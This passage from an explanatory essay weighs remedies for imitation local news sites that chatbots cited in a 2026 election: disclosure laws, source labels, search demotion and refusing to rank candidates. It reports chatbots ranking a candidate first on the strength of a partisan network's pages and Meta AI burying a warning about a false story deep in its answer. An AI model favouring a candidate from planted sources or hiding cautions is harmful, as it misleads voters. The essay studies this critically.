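Maine's disclaimer rule for state elections shows that lawmakers can cover unpaid websites. A federal version limited to sites that urge readers to vote a certain way would have missed the Beacon, while one that covered all sites promoting a candidate would also reach many bloggers and volunteers. A spending threshold could protect them, but the network cost so little that it might be exempt too. It may be better to apply the rule only to people who run several linked sites, since someone who runs ten about candidates is unlikely to be a casual blogger. Any version would depend on operators obeying it.

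Congress has shown little sign of passing such a law. The Congressional Research Service (2023, since updated) reports that both parties have proposed campaign finance bills in recent Congresses, but no major amendments have become law. On 7 December 2026, the reform group Issue One was still asking Congress, in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, to make digital advertisements follow the same rules as television and to require political advertisers to name their donors before election day.

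Two long-standing proposals, the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, have similar aims. As usually drafted, the Honest Ads Act covers paid online advertising and the DISCLOSE Act covers groups that spend more than $10,000, so neither would have had much effect on the network. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

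A rule requiring news sites to disclose their owners would cover the Beacon without anyone having to decide whether its articles urged a vote. But operators can comply while telling readers very little. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes conservative-leaning "local" sites that named the organisation behind them, Lincoln Media, only deep in their privacy policies. A useful rule would therefore have to specify where the notice must appear and bar owners from naming only a shell company. It would most burden small genuine outlets whose owners fear retaliation, such as one run by a reporter who covers the sheriff in a rural county. A court might also ask why a publisher should have to identify itself merely because it calls its work news.

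**Source labels.** A chatbot could put a short description beside a citation. For the Beacon, it might read "Website created in September 2026; no owner named; all articles about one candidate." Software could check most of these facts without judging anyone's politics. The label "partisan" is shorter but much easier to dispute, and applying it to a small newspaper by mistake could damage the paper's reputation. Registration dates can also mislead, because an old newspaper may have moved to a new web address.

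Labels also have to be easy to see. In the August test, Meta AI put a useful caution about one false story in the sixth paragraph of its answer, and Wack doubted that a warning so far down would help much. A label beside the link would be harder to miss, but many people would still read only the answer.

A search company could demote sites that are only a few weeks old and cover a single candidate. The rule would have applied to all ten one-candidate news sites and the ten opinion sites paired with them, but not to the Wolverine State Report, which covered several candidates. A new candidate's official website would also fit this description, so the company would have to exempt openly identified campaign sites. Operators could avoid demotion by registering domain names a year early and adding unrelated stories.

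Much of the harm would fall on new local outlets. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that chatbots are more likely to refer to local articles than to national ones and rarely use articles behind a paywall. This gives a free local start-up an unusual chance to reach readers, which it would partly lose if a filter mistook it for an imitation. The filter could make that mistake because a real site, such as one set up to cover a school closure, can also be new and cover a single subject. The company could reduce these errors by applying the rule only to election questions and letting outlets appeal, but a month-long appeal would be little help to a site that opened six weeks before a vote.

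Demotion would also bring accusations of political bias, whichever sites it affected. Chatbots cited left-leaning imitation news sites more often in NewsGuard's audit, so a filter might have removed more Democratic material from answers that autumn. But the Tow Center's *"Pink Slime" Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found that the vast majority of such sites belonged to the conservative Metric Media network. A filter that also covered older sites could therefore remove far more conservative sites than liberal ones. A company could defend unequal results more easily if it published its criteria in advance and applied them to both sides than if it drew up a list of banned sites in private.

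**Refusing to rank candidates** is the simplest change and probably the easiest to defend as neutral. ChatGPT would not have put McCann first or called the plan the most detailed, but it could still have cited the Beacon on McCann's policies. Refusal may not be the main protection, since Gemini cited none of the network's sites even in the 30 answers it did give NPR.

A refusal also leaves voters with less information, especially in local races that newspapers no longer cover. A voter may reasonably ask which candidates have plans to lower housing costs, and the candidates may differ a great deal. A chatbot could describe each candidate's position and link to their official website without naming a best plan. If one candidate had published nothing on the subject, the chatbot could say it had found no plan.
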